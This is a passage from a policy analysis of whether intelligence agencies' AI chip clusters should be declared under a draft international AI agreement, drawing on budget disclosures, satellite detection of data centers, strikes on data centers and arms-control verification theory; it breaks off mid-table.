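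Foreign analysts can now see the trend in the intelligence budget that Tenet wanted to hide from them. He had considered a change of less than 0.4 percent safe to disclose, and the total has changed by more than that in almost every year since. It rose by 12 percent, or $8.5 billion, between 2017 and 2018, but the published total does not show whether the extra money went to satellites, salaries or computers.

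The changes in the table are also an unreliable guide to Congress's judgement of the agencies. Spending fell by $7.8 billion in 2013, the largest drop in the series, but more than half of that came from sequestration, a set of automatic cuts across the federal government unrelated to how well the intelligence agencies were performing.

The disclosure of the military intelligence budget is the best evidence that officials no longer expect harm. No statute requires the Pentagon to publish the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but it has disclosed figures going back to 2007. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon released the latest figure on 30 October 2026 and said that doing so did not jeopardise any classified activities. The officials who decide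 on these releases can see any classified evidence of damage, and they have continued to publish. History News Network contrasted the releases of 1997 and 1998 with the sworn warnings that followed. That contrast is sharper now that the totals have appeared every year for almost two decades.

Publishing a budget breakdown could still be harmful. The government still refuses to provide one, and ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) repeats the rule that the government will disclose nothing classified beyond the total. An AI register that listed each site separately would resemble the protected program lines more than the published total. The closest equivalent to the budget total would be a single number for all the AI chips that a country's intelligence agencies use.

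### The NSA on a list of supercomputers

Something closer to a register appeared in July 1994. Gunter Ahrendt, at the University of Western Australia, kept a list of the world's most powerful computing sites and circulated it freely on the internet. Timothy May (1994) copied the top entries to a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, in a message archived as *NSA and CSS Computer Resources*. Two of the first four sites belonged to the NSA.

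Ahrendt rated each site against a single-processor Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s. A Japanese aerospace laboratory came first with a rating of 381. NSA headquarters at Fort Meade was second with 196, and an NSA site in Dallas was fourth with 142. The list included ten machines installed at Fort Meade, with the model of each and the number of processors in most. Nine were from Cray's companies and one was a Connection Machine with 512 processors. Dallas had four large Crays, and the list appears to show another four arriving by the second quarter of 1995, which would have doubled the site's capacity.

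The public information covered location, type, quantity and upcoming changes, which is most of what Article V would require. Only the serial numbers and a description of the interconnects were missing, and a specialist could have inferred much about the connections from the model names.

The list was unofficial, and May's copy does not show where Ahrendt got the NSA entries or how accurate they were. One entry was plainly speculative. It listed a special machine expected at Fort Meade at the end of 1996, with a rating of 7,407, or 38 times that of everything already installed there, and Ahrendt marked the number as a guess. A declaration would be more reliable, so an agency could fairly object that official confirmation would be useful to a rival.

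Even so, such an inventory reveals little about codebreaking. Readers of the mailing list cared a great deal about which ciphers the NSA could break, but May passed on only the machines, their ratings and an explanation of the unit, and drew no conclusion about any cipher. The agency's own 1995 article later gave one reason for caution by describing how far real programs fell short of a parallel machine's peak speed.

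Details of European intelligence services' computers have also become public. In April 2014 the newspaper Dagbladet used a document from Edward Snowden to report that the Norwegian Intelligence Service was buying a codebreaking computer called STEELWINTER, as part of a $100 million overhaul of its processing. The service replied only that it handled large amounts of data and needed relatively high computing power. STEELWINTER was based on an American design named WindsorBlue. Much more detail became public about WindsorBlue's successor.

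### What experts learned from WindsorGreen

In December 2016 an American security researcher searching the internet for exposed devices found a backup drive at New York University that required no username or password. It held hundreds of pages about WindsorGreen, a codebreaking computer developed by IBM, the university and the Department of Defense. The Intercept showed the documents, which dated from 2005 to 2012, to outside experts and described them in *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017). None of the documents were classified, though some bore warnings that restricted them to the US government.

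WindsorGreen's processor was an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip built for one kind of task. Its designers were moving from 90-nanometre to 32-nanometre technology. They expected at least twice WindsorBlue's performance from half the chip area, and they aimed to use half the power.

Experts inferred the machine's capabilities and likely uses from its design. Çetin Kaya Koç, a cryptographer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said it went beyond anything available commercially or in universities. He thought only codebreaking or computational biology could justify such an expensive machine. Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher, judged from the power and performance figures that it would easily beat the supercomputers on the public ranking at cryptographic work. Another specialist, who asked not to be named, thought it was mainly for guessing the passwords that protect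 data, and that it might also break older 1024-bit RSA keys.

The experts drew these conclusions about purpose from the architecture and did not need to know how many of the machines the NSA had bought.

The experts who had read the original documents were much less certain about particular targets and could only suggest likely uses. Schneier (2017), in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*, worked from the few details in the article and listed what remained unknown: what key lengths the machine could search, whether it was meant for public-key or ordinary ciphers, and whether it tried random keys or likely passwords. Some of the documents went online later.

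The advice to users hardly changed either. Huang said that even if WindsorGreen made an attack 100 times faster, longer keys would add far more protection than the speed-up removed. In a brute-force attack, adding seven bits to a key more than offsets a hundredfold speed-up. He thought the machine would have been most useful against methods that were already weak, such as SHA-1, a widely used algorithm for making digital fingerprints of files.

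The researcher who found the drive saw a different danger. He told The Intercept that China would have wiped out much of the American lead in supercomputing if it had downloaded the same files. A rival could use a detailed chip design to build a similar machine, even without learning anything about what the NSA can decrypt. This is a strong reason to protect blueprints, which a register would not contain. However, a foreign service would learn from an entry naming a custom chip that there was a design worth stealing.

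### How much the lack of recorded harm proves

No publicly documented loss of intelligence has been tied to any of these disclosures. This is weaker evidence that they did no harm than it would be in most fields, because such losses are hard to see. A government that decides the NSA is reading its messages changes its encryption without announcing it. The agency may notice only that some traffic has become unreadable, which could have many causes. If it does trace the loss to a disclosure, it has good reason not to confirm the other government's suspicion. The NSA declined to comment on WindsorGreen.

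The disclosed figures may also have been less sensitive than most. Tenet chose to release the 1998 budget total because it had hardly changed, and Congress required the publication of totals, not program lines. If officials release the figures they consider safe and withhold the dangerous ones, the releases should be harmless. This objection applies less to WindsorGreen, which leaked, and to the water records, which the NSA tried to keep secret. The absence of visible harm in those two cases is somewhat better evidence that disclosure did no harm, though outsiders could not tell if Chinese intelligence had quietly exploited the university leak.

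Snowden's 2013 disclosures are a stronger example for officials who want to show that disclosure does damage. Interest in privacy grew rapidly afterward, which helped turn encryption into an everyday consumer product, as The Intercept noted. Much of what the NSA had once been able to read became harder to read, which any agency would count as a loss, whatever the benefit to others.

It is less clear how much of the change Snowden caused. In a 2012 document, GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, reported that the volume of encrypted traffic had risen rapidly over the previous 18 months. Its targets were using a wider range of encryption and better passwords, which GCHQ attributed to greater awareness of security. The disclosures began a year later, so some of the later shift would have happened anyway.

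Snowden's disclosures also differ from what a register would list. His documents showed how the agencies got their intelligence, including by intercepting VPN handshakes and placing implants in routers. Targets could respond to these details with specific changes. A company could encrypt the links between its data centers, and a network operator could check its routers. The documents also contained quantities, such as program budgets and daily volumes of intercepted data, but knowing that the NSA handled 29 petabytes a day gave a target no specific way to protect itself.

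Quantities can't always be separated cleanly from methods. An unusual enough quantity can point to a method, as a cluster beside a cable station would, and a growth figure can hint at a new project. WindsorGreen was a computer, but it belongs with methods because the informative part was the chip's layout. Of the figures that became public in these cases, those for the machines at Fort Meade and Dallas were most like a register entry, and a target could not have learned from them which cipher to abandon.

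The agencies could test this better than any outsider because they know whether a particular target's traffic became harder to read in the months after Bluffdale released the water records or the university left its drive exposed, and whether intercepted messages mentioned either event. An agency that asks to keep its clusters out of a register could show that evidence to cleared officials.

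## What rival states can already observe

A declaration can harm security only by giving rivals information they don't already have, so the harm depends on what they can find out without it.

Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites and signals interception. American and Chinese agencies keep secret what they can see with theirs. But private researchers have published detailed findings based on commercial satellite images, public documents and company accounts. An intelligence service can use all of these alongside its own sources, so a capable rival knows at least as much as the researchers have published.

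### What each kind of evidence shows

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers search satellite images for cooling equipment around a building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory of the same size.

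The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of computing power, because a data center has to get rid of the heat its computers produce. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its size and its fans, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

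To calculate the number of chips from a site's power, an observer has to know which chips it contains. When Epoch AI doesn't know the type, it infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. This works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases analysts follow closely, but nobody regularly publishes what the NSA buys.

Satellite images reveal the most about a data center while it is being built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. The company announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Exposed foundations can also suggest how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Once the roof is on, little changes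 outside except the cars in the car park. The study found that satellite images are poorly suited to following a site's operations or to finding a data center whose location isn't already known.

Heat can show whether a finished building is running. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the data company SynMax reports flying a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt unit in Vineland that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place but cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit had no power yet. A foreign intelligence service could hardly fly a drone over an intelligence site, but Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises similar imaging from orbit. Both companies sell this kind of imagery and have an interest in praising it.

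Electricity records can be just as useful because a data center, unlike most commercial buildings, draws nearly constant power day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an observer needs the utility's cooperation to see these records. Utilities sometimes volunteer the information. In 2024, Memphis's utility marked two substations for xAI's Colossus data center on a Google Earth picture and gave the capacity of each.

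Local permits reveal plans for data centers. An air quality permit gives the number and size of a data center's backup generators, and the application often includes blueprints and the owner's name. However, a company may not build what its permit describes. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025.

Chip sales show who owns the chips, but not where they are or who is using them. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the customer, according to its *FAQ*. Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The United States can ask Nvidia and other American suppliers for their records, while China has to rely on public accounts and spies.

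### Where detection becomes unreliable

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, wanted to know how small a data center could be before these methods stopped working. They concluded that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might fail below that. The main reason is cooling:

| AI chips (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What is visible outside |
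|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have |

A cooling tower stands out on a building as small as the one in the first row. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, but only 3 percent of smaller buildings do. However, smaller data centers are more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. An observer looking for a 100-kilowatt load in electricity records would have to distinguish it from the loads of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

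The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on one open-source project, in which a program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four had a capacity of only 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. An intelligence service may do better by combining images with informants and intercepted messages. But recognising a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one.

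Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents. The percentage is older than the total and dates from November 2025, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

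Coverage has grown quickly since. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database, *Data Centers*, included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The 96 data centers in the database have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Most are in the United States, but the method also works abroad. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data center in the database. Seven percent would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

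Outsiders know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. This left about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction that removed around a million from this group, which had mistakenly included some of Oracle's chips. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the real remainder is closer to 2.4 million. Most of these probably belong to smaller cloud companies and other businesses, but any chips an intelligence agency bought directly would most likely be in this group too.

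### Three kinds of intelligence cluster

How much a declaration would add depends on the size of the cluster and on whose building it is in:

| Intelligence cluster | What a rival can already find out | What a declaration would add |
|---|---|---|
| Large government site, such as Utah | Location, floor area, maximum power, new construction | Number and type of AI chips, and the links between them |
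| Small government site | Perhaps the building, but rarely its computers | That it holds AI chips, and how many; sometimes the site itself |
| Leased space in a commercial building | The building, its owner and its approximate total capacity | Exact chips, and the tenant if the declaration names it |

The Utah Data Center's published technical load of 65 megawatts is more than six times the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection reliable. A foreign analyst can use Epoch AI's figures to estimate an upper limit on the site's chips. Four of the largest data centers in Epoch AI's database hold 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, depending on the type of chip. At those ratios, a 65-megawatt site filled with AI chips would hold 51,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents.

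The analyst has no good lower limit on the number of AI chips, because the building may contain mostly disk drives. A register in the form of Article V would show whether the NSA had 500 AI chips in Utah or 50,000. That would be new information to a rival, but the number of chips is by itself a poor guide to what the agency can decrypt or intercept. The register would reveal nothing new about the location.

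Satellites reveal less about a small government site. The smallest sites they reliably detect are more than 600 times the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Suppose an agency kept 500 H100-equivalents in an office building. A rival might know the building belonged to the agency, but its cooling equipment would look from above like that of any other office with a few chillers. The rival would learn from the register that the agency did serious computing there, and how much. If the rival had never connected the building with the agency, the entry might prompt it to look more closely, as with a cluster beside a cable landing.

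Images reveal least about leased capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the Google data center in Omaha has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but its *Google Omaha* marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative." Careful researchers who are unsure which part of Google uses the building would have little chance of detecting an intelligence agency that leased one hall of it.

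Arrangements of this kind are becoming more common. On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out AI chips, announced a plan with the defense contractor Leidos to provide AI computing for American intelligence agencies and the Department of War. The chips would be in data centers accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the secure premises where the government handles its most sensitive intelligence. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), Leidos would take on work that a commercial cloud company cannot do alone, such as obtaining the accreditation.

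The announcement tells rivals that the two companies intend to build classified clusters, which agencies would use to train and run models, analyse imagery, combine intelligence from several sources, and simulate cyberattacks. It gives no sites, sizes or dates, and leaves the amount of computing to depend on the agencies' needs and on federal funding.

A rival that found all of CoreWeave's existing buildings could still miss a classified hall. According to Epoch AI, the company has about 850 megawatts of active capacity, so a 10-megawatt hall would be little more than 1 percent of it. That is far smaller than the usual error in estimating the power of a single large site. The hall might also be in someone else's building.

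Other American military and intelligence work already runs in commercial data centers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Pentagon's main cloud program, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, uses the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. Kahn also reports that the US military used Amazon's cloud to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions.

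Article V would not require states to name these tenants, and the draft counts all the chips in one place as a single cluster, so an agency's chips could share an entry with its neighbours'. The description of the interconnects might still hint at the agency's presence, because a classified cloud has to be separate from the networks around it. A block of chips with no link to the rest of the building would attract attention, although a cautious bank might want the same isolation. If a different agreement required the tenant's name, each entry would give rivals information they could not get from satellite images.

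Declarations would reveal most to a rival at the same sites where other governments most need them. A state that suspected a secret 100-megawatt cluster could look for its cooling towers. But without a declaration, it would have few ways to check on a cluster of 2,000 chips or on what a tenant was doing in a rented hall.

### Location as a danger in itself

A rival that knows a cluster's address can use it without estimating what the cluster can do. It can watch the staff and try to recruit one of them, send a saboteur, look for the building's network connections, or give the coordinates to its air force. The agreement's drafters count on the threat of an air strike to deter cheating. An agency may therefore still worry about revealing an address, even though attempts to infer codebreaking power or intercepted volume from a building's size fail.

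In 2015 Utah's public safety commissioner, Keith Squires, told legislators that attention to the NSA's data center in the state had probably caused a rise in attempted cyberattacks on the state government, The Salt Lake Tribune (2015) reported. He said the state's computers had faced 25,000 to 30,000 attempts a day five years earlier and now had spikes of more than 300 million. He thought hackers believed they could reach the NSA site through state systems, and added that officials in other states had not seen such large increases.

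This is weak evidence. Squires compared an ordinary day in 2010 with the worst days of 2014, and he did not define an attack. Packet Storm, a computer security site, noted that most were probably automated scans, in which software tries huge numbers of addresses that no person chose. State computers had no connection to the NSA's, according to Fox Business' *Cyber-attacks on the rise against state computers in Utah*. The counts also kept rising after the publicity had faded. The state's chief information officer described peaks of 800 to 900 million a day when he asked for $19.5 million for a new building to house a cybersecurity center, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah state government now sees up to 900 million cyberattacks daily* (2018).

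Even if Squires was right, the cause was the fame of the Utah site, which newspapers around the world had written about. Amateur hackers would not learn of a new site from a confidential register unless it leaked, but a few foreign intelligence services would learn where to look.

The evidence of physical danger is much stronger. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States, Amazon announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service. Kahn said the strikes were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centers.

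On 1 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies, and a day later there were reports of another strike on Amazon's Bahrain site (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). That same week, the Guards released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The video opened with a blurred satellite view of the site, then switched to sharp night-time footage (The Next Web, 2026).

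In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The attacks retaliated for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Drones also hit Russia's largest data center, a 63-megawatt facility in Kaluga, and knocked several parts of it offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* described the series of attacks as an apparent attempt to hold back Russian AI.

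An agency can fairly argue from these cases that a wartime enemy may bomb its computers, but the cases don't show that declaring a large site would make this more likely. No AI register existed in 2026, yet the attackers found their targets. The Kaluga facility is almost exactly as powerful as the one in Utah, and no one can hide a building of that size from a state with satellites. The Utah site's exact coordinates have been on social media since at least 2016, in a post that Cyber Defense Magazine reproduced.

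This reply works for Utah and for the NSA's headquarters, but not for a rented hall. Iran's Fars News Agency said the purpose of the Bahrain attack was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The statement may have been an excuse for hitting a civilian business. If it was sincere, Iran knew where the building was and wanted to know whom it served. An attacker who cares whom a building serves would learn more from the tenant's name than from the address, and disclosing the name would also put the agency's commercial neighbours in greater danger.

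Secrecy about tenants did not protect the Amazon sites, however. An attacker that suspects any large commercial data center could be doing military work may decide to hit several. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any American military computing.

The harm from disclosing a site's address also depends on how far the site is from likely enemies. All the sites struck in 2026 were within reach of drones or missiles in a war that was already under way. The NSA's center in Utah is thousands of kilometres from any likely enemy, and a government with missiles that can reach it will already have the coordinates. Disclosing precise addresses would do more harm to clusters at overseas bases, or in leased halls in allied countries close to a possible war.

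An agency also has a reasonable objection to reporting changes of location. In a crisis, it might want to move some of its machines from a well-known site to several smaller ones. The 14 days' notice required by the draft would warn its rival, and the next update of the register would give the new addresses. Without these reports, the rival might not find the new sites by satellite if each drew less than 10 megawatts.

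## How draft agreements treat intelligence clusters, and what an exemption would cost

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has an emergency exception to its 14-day notice rule. A state could move AI chips first and report the move "as soon as practicable" if safety or security required it. An intelligence agency could then move its chips in a crisis without warning its rival, although the rival would learn the new locations soon afterwards.

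The draft makes no such exception to the duty to declare. An agency that wants to stay out of the register altogether needs a national-security exemption, a clause that frees defense or intelligence facilities from the duty. The exemption would protect the agency's secrets, but other governments could no longer check what its chips were doing. Arms-control negotiators have often faced this tradeoff between secrecy and verification, and political scientists have a theory of when they can resolve it.

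### When rivals can accept inspection

States spend heavily on arms even when both sides would be better off agreeing not to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect everything. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement, such as the weak points of a military base. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also make the state that provides it less secure.

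Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. The first state keeps to a deal if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and *G* is how much better off the state would be after succeeding than after being punished by its rival. The left-hand side is what the state risks. *S* is the value a deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The state loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the rival detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

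Sometimes a state's own satellites and spies make τ high enough. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. When a state's own tools are not enough, the other side has to reveal more until τ reaches the minimum that deters cheating. But τ also has a maximum, because a rival that learns too much may do better by attacking or building more arms than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and each monitors the other, as the United States and China would.

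Under this theory, a disclosure does harm if it improves the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. That is a more demanding test than section 6 of the National Security Agency Act, which requires no showing of harm. Disclosing the number of commercial GPUs in Utah probably wouldn't count as harmful under this test, but disclosing the address of a small cluster beside a cable landing might. The test may be too narrow for an intelligence agency, which is harmed when a target changes its encryption, even if no conflict follows.

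The trade-off is worst where other secrets are kept near what inspectors have come to see, as they would be in almost any NSA building. But negotiators can sometimes reduce it by changing the inspection. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, they asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The resulting treaty, signed in 1987, put thirty American inspectors outside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors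 monitored a plant in Utah in the same way.

Soviet leaders had also reexamined their own military's objections and, according to Coe and Vaynman, concluded that the resistance had more to do with hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. This is only one case, and missile factories differ from codebreaking centers, but it is another reason for cleared advisers to test an agency's objection before negotiators accommodate it.

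Iraq shows what can happen when nobody reduces the trade-off. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed the weapons programs. That office also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to the palaces and the office, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, seven years before the United States invaded. An intelligence agency that closed its clusters to inspection might likewise have no forbidden AI project to hide, and its rival would have no way of knowing that.

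### Why AI chips are a hard case

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two properties: distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widely used, close inspection exposes many other secrets. A technology with both problems falls into what they call the "dead zone".

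They sorted 24 military technologies this way and put five in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms-control agreement that covers any of these, and it has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone, even though the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. It has few other uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's forces. An American official explained in 1967 why inspections were still necessary, and his reasoning also applies to large data centers today. The United States could often locate nuclear facilities by itself, he wrote, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection."

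Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone, and policy efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They reasoned that an inspector would need to see how an AI system's software works to tell whether it is military or civilian, and that few states would allow this. A register of chips exposes no software, so it avoids the most damaging disclosure. It also gives less assurance, because it shows where the chips are but not what they are used for.

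*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are easier to monitor than most software because they are big physical installations that need power, cooling and specialised chips. But one cluster may serve commercial products, research, military programs and intelligence analysis. Someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and which sites support national-security work.

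Vaynman and Volpe did not test this theory on codebreaking machines. They excluded cryptologic capabilities from their cases because such capabilities support weapons but are not weapons themselves. They add that most of the technologies they excluded would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore have no precedent for counting an intelligence agency's computers.

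### What the AI proposals ask of an agency

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would put every declared cluster under continuous verification. The possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. Paragraph 5 relaxes this for sensitive sites. The Coalition Technical Body would consider how likely a cluster was to be used for AI and how much it mattered to national security. A sensitive site might get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

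The commentary names intelligence agencies and militaries as the likely beneficiaries. It says that they may want no monitoring at all, and that some of their clusters may exceed the threshold while doing work unrelated to AI, but it still calls for someone to verify that the work is unrelated. It also acknowledges that different rules for different clusters could weaken support for the agreement if states thought them unfair.

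Paragraph 5 changes how inspectors check a site, but the site's register entry must still be as detailed as any other. Paragraph 3 is a greater threat to an agency, because a cluster's owner must switch off its chips if the available methods cannot give enough assurance about it. An agency that rejected every workable check could lose the use of its machines, so it would have good reason to help design a check it could accept, or to oppose the agreement from the start.

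Article IV would cause an agency far more trouble than the register would. A training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The state would also have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all training code and data. The drafters expect some of the data to be classified and propose access logs and a ban on unauthorised copying.

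Suppose the NSA wanted to train a model on intercepted Chinese messages. If the Utah Data Center were full of H100s, it would pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about three minutes. Before the run could start, international staff would have the right to examine the messages, and a Chinese inspector would have to sign the approval. No signals-intelligence agency could agree to this. An agency could instead keep its training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or use existing models without retraining them. The technical body may also grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, but the draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and China could veto an exception for the NSA. The data review and the approval rule give agencies their best argument against the draft, and negotiators could answer it by changing Article IV without exempting anyone from declaration.

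In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI on state secrets and that future treaties may have to govern even those uses. They call these assumptions pessimistic but adopt them because a check that satisfies an intelligence agency should also satisfy a bank or a hospital. If every cluster had the same secrecy-preserving check, none would need special treatment, which would remove the fairness problem that worries Scher and colleagues. However, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, though they probably could after five years of serious effort.

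### Laws that exempt security services

Existing laws often give security services more leeway than these proposals do. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whoever operates them.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 is closer to a register. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing must publish each site's municipality, floor area, installed power, data traffic, volume of stored data, and energy and water use. The list covers nearly every fact that outsiders used, or wished they had, when they tried to work out what the NSA was doing in Utah. The directive exempts data centers that serve defense and civil protection but does not name intelligence agencies. A commercial building with a single intelligence tenant would probably still have to report.

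In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies, individuals and other "organizations or entities" to report very large clusters to the federal government, including their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting section neither exempted government clusters nor expressly included them, and the order left AI for military and intelligence purposes to a separate national security memorandum. The reporting threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s in an 8-bit format, so even a full Utah site would only just have reached it.

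None of these laws is a strong precedent for a treaty exemption. They regulate businesses and other organizations within a government's own territory, and no rival state relies on the reports for its safety. If a defense ministry leaves its data center out of an energy database, the database is slightly less complete, but a site left out of a declaration under an AI agreement could be the one the other side fears most.

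The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a better precedent. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives for a weapon. They defend the omission because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and Iran might have refused any deal that required it. The deal could leave the bases out because a bomb needs fissile material, which the monitored facilities produce. In an AI agreement, chips take the place of fissile material, so an exemption modelled on the Iran deal could cover an agency's offices and its special-purpose codebreaking machines, but not a hall full of GPUs.

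### How fast an exempt cluster could break the limit

The cost of an exemption depends on what an agency, or a government using the agency as cover, could do with chips that nobody else may count. At the draft's assumed speed of about 990 trillion useful FLOP per second for each chip, a Utah-sized site with 52,000 H100s would take this long to reach the banned total:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (52,000 × 990 trillion) ≈ 19,400 seconds, or 5.4 hours

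With the denser mix of chips found in some commercial data centers, the site could hold 80,000 H100-equivalents and would need 3.5 hours. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes. The last column shows the largest training run a cluster could complete in 90 days, the interval between updates of the register. The bottom row is the number of H100s that the spy agencies' secret $9 billion chip request would have bought at 2025 prices.

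| Exempt H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Largest run in 90 days, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 0.12 |
| 500 | 23 days | 4 |
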